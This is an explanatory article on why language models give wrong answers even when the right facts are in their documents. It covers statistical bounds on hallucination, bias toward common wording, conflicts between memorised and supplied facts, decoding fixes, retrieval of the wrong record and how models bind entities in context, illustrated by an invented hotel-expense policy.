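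err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, sr is the share of one-offs and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the third term is about 0.005, so it reduces the 20% only slightly. The bound is uninformative for capital cities, because every capital appears many times and sr is close to zero. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this. Training data contain no information about answers that never appear in them, so one can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. No training method can then distinguish them from wrong answers better than by chance.

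Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on small models. They first trained models that choose each item from the previous one alone, using film records in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theorem allows a rate that far below the share of one-off facts because miscalibration rose too. They then trained four older neural language models on invented biographies and deliberately miscalibrated them by repeating some examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repetition late in training increased hallucinations, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8 to 10%. The link between one-off facts and errors looks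 solid in these experiments, but the effect of miscalibration evidently depends on how and when it arises.

### When the answer is in the context

The one-off argument does not imply that a model must misread a hotel limit in its prompt. The proof requires that the model's output be independent of the right answer. When the prompt contains the 2026 policy, it contains the right answer, so the output can depend on that answer even if no training text ever mentioned the company. The model then has to find the figure and copy it. Copying follows a regular pattern that a model can learn from other texts, much as it learns spelling. This is an inference from the proof's assumptions, and Kalai and colleagues do not state it as a result.

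Kalai and Vempala distinguish errors about the world from errors about a source that the model has received. They write that there is "no clear statistical argument" for why the second kind must occur, since one could check each output against the source and discard the bad ones. This checking is difficult in practice, as the detectors that Bao and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on difficult summaries. Still, the information needed to avoid the error is available, which it isn't for an unknown birthday.

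A later refinement of the theory, by Das and Srivastava (2026) in *Innovation*, depends on the same assumption. They study how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. They show that a model that produces such statements will, with high probability, hallucinate, and that more training data alone does not remove the problem. Their framework has no prompts and treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. "The 2026 limit for Germany is 180 euros" is outside the training data, but once the policy is in the context, it is no longer as likely to be true as the same sentence with 150.

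The general theorem, which relates a model's error rate to err_iiv, still applies to prompts that contain documents. But if the model can tell supported answers from unsupported ones, err_iiv is close to zero. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is then zero or negative, so any error rate satisfies it. Kalai and colleagues' analysis leaves two main possible reasons why a model would fail to make this distinction when the context contains everything it needs.

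One cause of error is imperfect fit, which means that the model cannot represent the right rule or that training has not found it. The paper's example of the first is an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", this model can't use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" is too far back. If the "She" and "He" versions of the prompt are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, even though the answer is in the prompt. Current models can use words that are much further back, but a model that picks up "hotel limit" and "Germany" and gives too little weight to "contractors" will make a similar mistake.

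Letter counting is a more recent example of poor fit. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the theorem reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The word is in the prompt, but the model receives it as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled out the word and found one D. Newer models mostly count letters correctly. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly in 80.3% of 3,000 attempts without reasoning and in 99.3% with a high reasoning setting. The two Claude models made no errors in either setting.

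The other possibility is that the prompt is unfamiliar. OpenAI's example is asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Models may have seen few questions like it, and some answer wrongly. Company documents could easily cause the same difficulty. A rate table that has lost its column headings, or a contract in which clause 14 replaces clause 3 without explicit notice, may not resemble anything in the training data. How often this happens is unknown, since companies rarely know what was in that data.

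Another reason not to apply the theorem directly to a company assistant is that it concerns pretrained models, and companies use models that developers have trained further, partly to reduce false answers. According to OpenAI's preprint, hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. To prove that they are avoidable in general, the preprint describes a system that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Because this system never hallucinates, it can't be calibrated in the theorem's sense. The pretrained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and further training made it less so. This is consistent with further training having reduced hallucinations, but doesn't prove that it did.

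OpenAI also warns that search does not prevent every hallucination. It doesn't help when a model misreads its input, as in letter counting. And when search finds no convincing answer, the usual scoring methods still reward guessing over abstaining, as a later section discusses.

### The pull of likely wording

If imperfect fit is the main suspect, the next step is to ask which way the errors lean. McCoy and colleagues predicted that they would lean toward common wording, and their reasoning uses Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to the product of two factors:

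P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. In a copying task, only one output fits, so the first factor should determine the output. But if the model's estimate of fit is slightly off, several outputs remain plausible, and the more common ones have an advantage.

Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that the policy set an unusual limit of 187 euros. The model's reading of the context favors 187 over 180 by five to one, but 180 is ten times as common in ordinary text. Multiplying the two gives odds of two to one for 180, so the model ranks 180 first even though no document contains it. If its reading of the context had favored 187 by a hundred to one, the combined odds would have been ten to one for 187, the correct answer.

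To test the prediction, McCoy and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, tasks in which the input fully determines the answer. GPT-4 reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. Its accuracy at swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it ranged from 83% for likely results to 2% for unlikely ones. When counting words in a list, models were often most accurate on multiples of ten, which are also the most common numbers in text. All the tests ran at temperature zero, so random sampling did not cause the errors.

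One test is quite similar to misreading a document. The researchers took ordinary sentences, replaced one word in each with a less expected one, and shifted every letter 13 places in the alphabet. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded the results, they produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons" with "changed" in place of "chanted", an error that an employee reading only the decoded version would have had no reason to suspect.

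These results come from older models, from 2023 and 2024, and McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected failures, so the percentages do not apply to reading a travel policy. The same team then tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did much better overall than the earlier models, especially on unusual versions of common tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters. But on the letter-shifting code, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the right answer was unlikely text.

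In 2024, reasoning reduced the pull toward likely answers but did not remove it. Models' near-perfect letter counting in 2026 suggests that simple tasks of this type have become much easier for them. But that test did not vary how likely the right answer was, so it can't show whether the pull is gone.

Even this evidence does not tie the errors to next-token prediction in particular. McCoy and colleagues say that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how likely a text is. The bias toward common wording in these tests also differs from a model's bias toward specific facts it remembers, which the next section examines.

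### Does writing one token at a time matter?

In one sense, next-token prediction matters very little, because it does not limit how well a model could, in principle, take the rest of its answer into account. The probability of a whole text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so any distribution over whole texts can be written as a next-token predictor. Kalai and Vempala point out that training on next tokens and training on whole documents have the same objective. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, a 2026 conference paper, establishes a one-to-one correspondence between next-token models and a class of models that score complete sequences.

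OpenAI's preprint makes the same argument about its own theorem, which covers any model fitted to the distribution of texts. It says that writing word by word is statistically no more significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time. The 2026 version by Kalai and colleagues puts more emphasis on next-word training and identifies it as the source of the pressure to hallucinate. Both descriptions are defensible, because developers use next-token prediction to fit the model to text, but the proof doesn't use the order in which the model writes its tokens.

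But the equivalence ignores how much computation an answer takes. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and a hard question may need more than that before the first word of the answer. To study what happens when a model answers anyway, Zhang, Press and colleagues wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to solve (*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, 2023). GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" in about 96% of its replies and ChatGPT in 98%. On average, GPT-4 was right 17% of the time and ChatGPT 40%. Within each of the three sets of questions, the right answer was always the same, so a model that leaned toward the other answer would score very low. After giving a wrong answer, the models went on to justify it.

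One of the three sets resembles the situation of a company assistant, because the prompt contained all the facts. It listed 12 one-way flights and asked whether a series of them led from one city to another. The right answer was always no. In one example, GPT-4 answered yes and gave a route that included a flight from city K to city G. When asked in a separate session whether that flight was on the list, it correctly answered no. Across the three sets, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims in this way, and ChatGPT identified 67%.

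Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. The model could read the list well enough to reject the flight, so ignorance doesn't explain the false claim. Once the reply began with "Yes", that word was part of the context, and an invented flight was a more natural continuation than a retraction. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) similarly describes how wrong text already in the context strengthens the association with the wrong answer. The breakfast allowance in the hotel example could arise the same way. If an employee asks whether breakfast is included and the reply opens with "Yes", a specific amount is a likely next detail.

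Error rates were similar at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 0.9. Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated all the errors on one set of questions and cut error rates to 10% or less on the second set and 30% or less on the flight questions. When a model still failed, an early mistake in its reasoning usually led to further false claims. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) generalizes this, proposing that the chance of a fully correct chain of reasoning falls exponentially with the number of steps a problem needs.

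That proposal is about harder problems, and it doesn't mean that a model does worse on a given question when it reasons for longer. In the 2026 letter-counting test, none of the six models was less accurate on any item with high reasoning than with no reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had already seen GPT-4 identify a mistake and correct its answer in a few cases, and they suggested training models on examples of such corrections. A reasoning model still produces one token at a time, but it can write down 160, take the date on the policy into account and replace the figure before the employee sees anything.

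## Why does a model answer from memory when the document says otherwise?

The hotel example shows a knowledge conflict. The model answered 150 euros from memory, although the 2026 policy gave the figure as 180. Both sources affect the scores of the possible next tokens, and the model usually outputs the figure with the highest score. It has no built-in component that compares the two sources and picks one.

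### Two routes to one set of scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. Each of these adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

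Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. When the model is about to write the limit, each head weights every token so far and adds information drawn mostly from the tokens with the highest weights. Some heads, known as copying heads, raise the scores of the tokens they attend to. If a copying head puts most of its weight on "180" in the 2026 policy, 180 becomes a more likely next token.

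A feed-forward network works on one position at a time. It compares the vector at that position with thousands of patterns learned in training, and each matching pattern adds its stored vector. This is how the network supplies associations from memory. For example, a pattern that responds to hotel limits in western Europe might raise the score for "150".

For a vector x entering a layer, the two steps are:

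x_mid = x + Σ_h Attn_h

x_next = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

Attn_h is what head h adds, and FFN is the feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for each token. Apart from a rescaling step, each score is a sum of contributions from the model's parts. In an invented example, the attention heads add 3.1 to the score of 180 and 0.4 to that of 150, while the feed-forward networks add 0.2 and 3.2. The scores are then 3.3 for 180 and 3.6 for 150, so the model ranks 150 first even though the copying heads found the right figure. Slightly stronger copying or slightly weaker recall would have reversed the order.

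Researchers can watch this competition with the logit lens, a technique that applies the final conversion to the vector after each layer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, used it on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" In every model family they examined, the remembered answer and the answer in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

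Some attention heads promote remembered facts. Fouilhé and colleagues cite evidence that heads that favor the context can start to favor memory, and vice versa, when the conflict between the two changes slightly.

### Weak copying and strong recall

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for the two routes in unsupported answers that a model had produced on its own. They studied Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked the hallucinations. They measured each route with its own score:

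- The external context score asks whether the model writes something close to what an attention head is looking at. For each head, it takes the 10% of context tokens with the most attention, averages their final-layer vectors, and computes the cosine similarity between this average and the vector at the current position in the answer.
- The parametric knowledge score asks how much a feed-forward network changes the prediction. It uses the logit lens just before and just after the network, and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero if they are identical.

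Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher average context scores in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, though the correlation was moderate (0.41). Feed-forward networks in the later layers changed the predictions more when the model hallucinated.

These results are correlational, and both scores are proxies, as Sun and colleagues say. A feed-forward network that changes the prediction a lot may be supplying a remembered fact, or it may be fixing the grammar.

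They then replaced the attention patterns of 32 copying heads with random noise in one experiment, and multiplied the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten in another. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful answers far more than the same changes to nearby heads and networks did. This is causal evidence that the model needs these parts to produce truthful answers. It doesn't show that ordinary hallucinations arise because the same parts malfunction, since multiplying a network's output by ten is a much cruder disturbance than anything that happens in normal use.

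A third experiment comes closer to showing that. When the two scores indicated a likely hallucination, the team strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks. GPT-4o, used as the judge, tended to rate the resulting answers as more truthful. The explanation predicts this improvement, but the improvement was limited, and the team tested only three Llama models.

Llama-2-7B's attention heads usually attended to the right passage even when the model's answer contradicted the document. *ReDeEP* reports that they did so in 77.5% of the hallucinated answers it examined, again with GPT-4o as judge. The information reached the residual stream, but the model lost it later. The paper suggests that other heads may suppress what the copying heads supply, but does not test this.

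The two scores also leave much unexplained. The better version of *ReDeEP* reached an AUC of 0.75 when detecting Llama-2-7B's hallucinations on RAGTruth, compared with 0.73 for the best rival method. (AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random truthful one, so guessing scores 0.5.) If weak copying and strong recall accounted for nearly all the errors, and the scores measured them well, the AUC should be much closer to 1.

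### Planting a conflict

Another way to study knowledge conflicts is to create them. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. To find out what six models remembered, they first asked each question without a document. They then supplied a document containing either the original answer or an altered one.

This design can detect when a model keeps a wrong answer from memory although the document is right, and when it abandons a correct answer for a wrong one in the document.

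| Model | Kept a wrong memory against a correct document | Dropped a correct memory for a wrong document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 4% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 63% |

*ClashEval*'s best-known finding, that models replace a correct answer from memory with a document's wrong one more than 60% of the time, holds for two of the six models tested. All six followed a wrong document far more often than they ignored a correct one. The test deliberately included many altered documents, so neither column estimates how often these errors happen in practice.

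It is unclear whether the errors in the right-hand column count as failures for a company assistant. If a policy contains a typo and the model repeats it, the reply is false but supported by the document. Most companies would rather have that than a model that quietly corrects their policies, because they can find and fix the document. The left-hand column shows the failure this section is about. Its rate of 4 to 7% is high given that the model had a single short document that stated the answer outright.

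In one test, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults. It answered 20 mg from memory, but the correct answer was 30 mg. Given the original document, it answered 30. When they changed the figure in the document to 45, it answered 45, but when they changed it to 3, 12 or 300, it went back to 20. The model evidently didn't apply a simple rule such as "always trust the document".

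### What decides the winner

One influence is how plausible the document's figure seems. *ClashEval* found that models followed a document less often the further its figure was from the one they remembered. This protects against misprints but could also cause errors when an unusual figure is correct. If a company allows 600 euros a night during a trade fair, a model may treat that as less believable than 160.

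A model is also less likely to follow the document when it is more confident in its remembered answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the model gave to its answer when it had no document. Among the models whose probabilities were available, the rate of following the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points for every 10 points of additional confidence, depending on which of the six subjects was tested.

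How a document presents a claim helps explain why earlier studies disagreed sharply. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares a 2021 experiment in which models answered from memory about 47% of the time with a later one in which they followed the document about 96% of the time. The first experiment swapped one name in an existing passage, leaving details that still fitted the original name. The second used fluent passages written to support the new answer. The models also came from different generations, so the passages may not explain the whole gap. But Fouilhé and colleagues found that each of 31 models was more likely to give the document's answer when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens replaced a bare false statement.

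Jeripity Venkata also tested five recent models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. When one contradicting sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In a second test, the contradicting sentence came after the model's own answer from memory. Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. An assistant that replies from memory first and searches the company's files only when the employee objects would create the same situation.

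In that second test, all five models followed the document less often when the fact was better known, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Llama 4 Maverick followed it on 85% of the most obscure facts and 54% of the best-known ones. How often a fact changes may also matter. *DynamicQA*, a 2024 study summarized in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), found that models were less likely to adopt the answer in the supplied text when a fact was changeable or disputed, and that this predicted their behavior better than the fact's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no effect from changeability, but most of those questions concerned stable facts, such as a book's author. The difference between stable and changeable facts matters to companies because tax rates and minimum wages are both well known and changeable.

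The wording of the request can outweigh all these other factors. Models nearly always answered from the document when Jeripity Venkata told them to use only that, but followed the same document between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. Less obvious changes in wording can matter just as much. Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing the question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of answers Qwen3-14B gave from memory by up to 95 percentage points.

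Larger models generally relied more on memory in the same experiments, partly because they had memorized more facts. Training after pretraining had no consistent effect. It reduced reliance on memory by about 13 points in the Qwen3 models but increased it by about 21 in one version of Ministral 3. A company therefore can't infer how much a model will rely on the company's documents from the model's size or from a test with different wording.

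### When the document contradicts common sense

Conflicts are hardest when the model is confident in its memory and the document is implausible. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) includes about 1,000 such conflicts, created from multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water. The supplied text explains at length that wood is magnetic, which is the expected answer. The instructions tell the model to use only the supplied text.

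Without any text, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly. With the false texts, it gave the answer supported by the text only 47.5% of the time. People answered 95% of a sample correctly, so the texts were clear enough to answer from. Larger models did not reliably follow the text more closely, and changing the sampling settings made little difference.

Most users would welcome a model's refusal to call wood magnetic. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that developers mainly train models to be accurate about the world, which can conflict with following the supplied text. *FaithEval* also lists the true answer among the options, which may make it easier for the model to answer from memory. Its results therefore don't reliably show how often a model will misreport a hotel limit, but they do show that a model told to use only the documents may still answer from memory.

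*FaithEval* tested models released up to September 2024, and newer models got near-perfect scores in Jeripity Venkata's first test. Comparing the two sets of figures can't show how much models have improved, because Jeripity Venkata's test replaced one director or author with another, which is much more plausible than *FaithEval*'s claim that wood is magnetic.

### Having the facts without using them

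Even when a model doesn't have to choose between a remembered answer and a different one in the document, it can have all the facts it needs and fail to apply them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built two tests to distinguish this failure from a lack of knowledge.

The first test has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then a fact that rules out one of them, and the model must name the other. The team also asked about the deciding facts separately. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of cases. In about 61% of those errors, it had answered both of the separate questions correctly. A higher reasoning setting cut its error rate to 6.2%, and the lowest error rate of any model was 2.5%.

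All of that knowledge came from memory. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles into the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors. The error rate of the worst combination, DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, fell from 37.2% to 3.4%. This is encouraging for retrieval, because supplying the relevant facts removed most of the errors even when the model already had those facts in memory.

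The second test is closer to office work, because the prompt states the deciding condition. It consists of 500 everyday choices in which a common association suggests the wrong option. In one, an employee has to send payroll proof of a mistaken toll charge. The payroll office only scans what it receives, but the toll agency won't refund the money without the original receipt. The employee should therefore send payroll a copy, but one model chose the original. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2. These rates don't apply to ordinary requests, because the questions were designed to make the wrong option tempting and language models helped to write them.

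Hu and colleagues explain both results with a model of competing associations. Under their assumptions, the odds of the tempting answer against the right one depend on how often each association occurred in training:

P(tempting | prompt) / P(right | prompt) ≳ [π(tempting) / π(right)] × [c(tempting) / c(right)]

Here π is the frequency of an association in training, and c is how strongly the association, once active, leads to its answer. This resembles the earlier example in which the model preferred a common 180 euros to an unusual 187. But the formula assumes that the prompt favors neither association, and the question here is whether a document can change that. A more general version lets the prompt favor the right answer by a limited factor, which a large enough difference in frequency can still overcome.

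In Hu and colleagues' data, all the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. This counts against the simplest form of the explanation, that models just prefer familiar names. The researchers conclude that specific associations, such as the link between a person and an award, pull models toward the wrong answer. They describe their evidence as behavioral because they could not see inside the models or their training data.

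In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of three small open models to steer them toward correct answers, though without supplying documents. This fixed up to 22% of errors on questions that a model could answer when they were worded differently, but less than 8% where it seemed to lack the fact. So at least some wrong answers come from models that hold the right one.

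### Subtracting the memory

If memory pulls answers away from the document, then removing its influence should make answers more faithful. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, tested this with a method called context-aware decoding. The model scores each possible next token twice, once with the documents and once without them. The program then combines the two scores:

adjusted score(y) = (1 + α) · logit(y | context, question) − α · logit(y | question)

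A logit is a token's score before softmax, and y is the candidate token. The second term represents the model's output from memory alone, and α sets how much of it to subtract. With α = 0, the answer is unchanged.

Suppose the model leans toward the remembered 150 euros even with the 2026 policy in front of it. With invented scores and α = 1:

| Figure | Score with documents | Score without documents | Adjusted score | Probability before | Probability after |
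|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 150 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

Before the adjustment, 150 has the highest score. But the documents have raised the score of 180 by 1.5 and lowered that of 150 by 0.5. The method amplifies these changes, so 180 overtakes 150. It would also amplify a rise in the score of the outdated 160 euros, because it doesn't distinguish current policies from old ones.

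Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose supporting documents contain a substituted answer. LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the method. They also tested it on MemoTrap, which asks a model to end a proverb with an unexpected word. With ordinary decoding, models tend to finish "Better late than" with "never" even when asked to use "early". The method raised LLaMA-30B's MemoTrap score from 25.8% to 50.6%.

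These gains are causal evidence about the model's behavior, because the team changed only the weight given to the prediction the model makes without the document, and the answers moved toward the document. Among OPT models, the gain in these tests grew with size, which fits the finding that larger models rely more on memory.

The results don't show that a remembered fact caused each error. The document-free prediction also reflects the model's general preference for common wording, and the proverb test probably measures that preference more than stored facts about the world. LLaMA-30B improved from 23.8% to 34.0% even on the original questions, which had no planted conflicts. Some of that gain may come from conflicts already present, and some may come from the passage having more influence on the answer. Because the method works on the final scores, its results can't confirm ReDeEP's account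 of which parts of the network are responsible.

Even with the adjustment, LLaMA-30B failed to give the document's answer on 62% of NQ-Swap questions. Either setting α to 1 didn't reduce the influence of the model's memory enough, or the model had other problems, such as misreading the passage.

Subtracting memory can also do harm when memory is right. FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, gained only 2 to 4 points on NQ-Swap and lost 1.5 to 3 points on the original questions, which it had seen in training. The title of *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) suggests that researchers were still trying to avoid such losses. *CUB* (2025) used nine models to compare seven techniques for making models use their context. Most of the techniques could not handle the full range of documents that real searches return, and many performed better on simple artificial data than on realistic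 data. Memory is therefore one cause among several, and its importance varies with the document.

### When a company gives a common word its own meaning

Knowledge conflicts can also be about what a word means. In this invented example, a company's glossary defines an active customer as one who has bought something within the past 90 days. On June 30, an analyst gives the assistant the glossary and the following list, and asks how many active customers there are.

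| Customer | Last purchase | Last login |
|---|---|---|
| A | June 12 | June 28 |
| B | April 20 | April 20 |
| C | January 10 | June 29 |
| D | February 3 | June 27 |
| E | November of last year | December of last year |

By the company's definition, the answer is two, because customer A bought something 18 days ago and customer B 71 days ago. In everyday language, an active customer is someone who uses the service, which suggests A, C and D. If the assistant replies "three", it contradicts the glossary, even though it may have read every date correctly. The analyst may not notice, because three is plausible.

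This conflict is harder to see than the one over the hotel limit, because a limit of 90 days is plausible and the glossary doesn't contradict any fact in the model's memory. The ordinary sense of "active", which appears in a great many training texts, competes with the company's sense, which appears in one short sentence. In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments, short bare statements were also less persuasive than full passages.

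A model can report a hotel limit by copying the figure from the policy, but to count active customers it has to apply the definition to every row. It could quote the 90-day rule correctly in its first sentence and then count by logins. The nearest published evidence is Hu and colleagues' everyday test, in which models read a condition in the prompt and still chose the more familiar option. That test did not use company glossaries, so it is unknown how often models make this mistake.

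To test whether the everyday meaning caused the mistake, the company could replace "active customer" with an invented term, such as "Q90 customer", in both the glossary and the question, and ask again several times. If the assistant reliably answers "two", the familiar wording was probably the cause. If it still answers "three", it may be miscounting the days. If the search never put the glossary into the context, the mistake was a retrieval error, because the model had only the everyday definition.

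## Why does it mix up similar records, people and versions?

In the hotel example, a model can wrongly answer 160 euros even without any influence from its memory. It takes the figure from the 2025 policy in its context and applies it to 2026. This kind of mix-up is especially likely with company records, because many of them differ only in a date, a name or a clause. The search may retrieve only the wrong record, or the model may have the right record and still take the figure from the one beside it.

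### A test with Treasury statements

A November 2026 study by the AI vendor Seekr separates these two sources of error. Seekr put 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements to Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B under three conditions, as Sugue (2026) reported in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*.

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right statement | 95.0% correct | 92.5% correct |
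| The right statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% correct | 87.5% correct |
| The results of a search across all statements | 37.1% of answered questions correct | 30.4% of answered questions correct |

Given only the right statement, Llama missed 4 of the 80 questions and Qwen missed 6, so both could read a statement well. With statements from other years added, Llama missed 8 more and Qwen missed 4 more. A retrieval failure can't explain these extra errors, because the right statement was still in the context.

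The search lowered scores far more, by a further 48 percentage points for Llama and 57 for Qwen. Seekr attributes most of this drop to the search picking the wrong record. The comparison is a little rough because the last row leaves out questions that the models did not answer. Counting those as errors would lower the scores in that row further.

The loss after retrieval is based on very few answers. If the extra statements made no real difference, any answer that changed would be equally likely to get better or worse. Eight losses and no gains would then occur by chance about once in 256 tries, and four losses and no gains once in 16. The evidence is weaker if some answers improved while others got worse. Llama's result is therefore fairly convincing, but Qwen's would not be convincing on its own.

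None of the three conditions added unrelated text of the same length, so some of the loss may come from the longer context, which the next section covers. Seekr's evidence that similarity caused the loss comes from attribution, a way of tracing which source shaped an answer. The study's author, Ben Faircloth, leads AI strategy and research at Seekr. Both models date from 2024. The study is most useful for its design, which any company could repeat with its own records and a current model.

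### Why a search returns the wrong year

The 2025 policy contains every important word in the question "What is the 2026 hotel limit for employees in Germany?" except the year. A keyword search will therefore score the 2025 and 2026 policies almost equally, and a search by meaning may not do much better, because both policies cover the same subject. If the system has split the documents into passages and the year appears only on the title page, the two passages on hotel limits may be identical except for the amount.

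Financial reports have the same problem. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues point out in *FinRank*, a set of test questions about US company filings, that similar facts recur across sections of a filing, across reporting periods and across comparable companies. An answer can even have the right number but be based on the wrong evidence.

When two passages are nearly identical, a small bias in the search can determine which one ranks higher. Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found such a bias in eight models that search by meaning. He measured the likelihood each model assigned to two rival answers to a factual question and compared how it ranked passages containing them. The models tended to rank the passage with the more likely answer higher, even when the passages were otherwise identical, and even when that passage stated a different relation from the one in the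 question.

In the hotel case, such a search model might rank the policy with the more usual figure higher, whatever its year. This is an extrapolation, since Goldberg tested general knowledge, not company policies. Still, the finding means that learned associations can affect an answer before the language model receives any documents.

A search can also find some of the records a question needs and miss the others. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) ran keyword searches over 2,163 documents from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's archive of company filings. Six searches, each returning five passages, found everything needed for 57% of questions, but for only 10% of questions about an investment manager's three largest holdings. A model that receives two of the three holdings may well list the fourth largest in place of the missing one.

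### How a model keeps track of what belongs to what

Even when the right record reaches the context, the model has to keep track of which figure belongs to which year and which group of employees. Researchers call this binding. In a typical test, a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, it must link Bob to Thailand. The experimenters made up this link, so the model can't have learned it in training. The link has to be in the activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads.

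Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with the same tag, which they call a binding ID. The tag is a vector that the model adds to its representation of each word:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here e is an entity such as Alice, a is an attribute such as France, and k is the pair's number. The f terms represent the words, and the b terms are the tags. When the model is asked about Bob, it looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

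If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30B, an early open model. They estimated the difference between the tags of the first and second pairs by averaging over many prompts. Without changing the text, they added this difference to the activations for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second.

Accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 99% to 0%, and on questions about the second from 100% to 3%. Swapping the names' tags as well made the pairs match again, and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Using random vectors in place of the tags barely reduced accuracy. This is strong causal evidence that the model used something like tags to answer.

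Two further results help explain conflation. The closer together two tags are, the less reliably the model distinguishes them. The model also slightly favored attributes that came later in the text, regardless of which entity they belonged to. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in all sufficiently large models of two families, LLaMA and Pythia, but also found a question-answering task that the models solved without them.

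Those experiments mostly used two pairs, far fewer than a company's rate table contains. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups of linked words in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They found that a model combines three ways of looking up an answer:

- The positional mechanism uses the place of a group in the list, such as "the second one".
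- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, such as the name Ann, to find what belongs to it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer word itself.

A transformer can only look back at earlier tokens. When it processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet read "tea", so it cannot store the drink with the name. To answer "Who loves tea?", it therefore needs another way to find Tim, which the reflexive mechanism provides.

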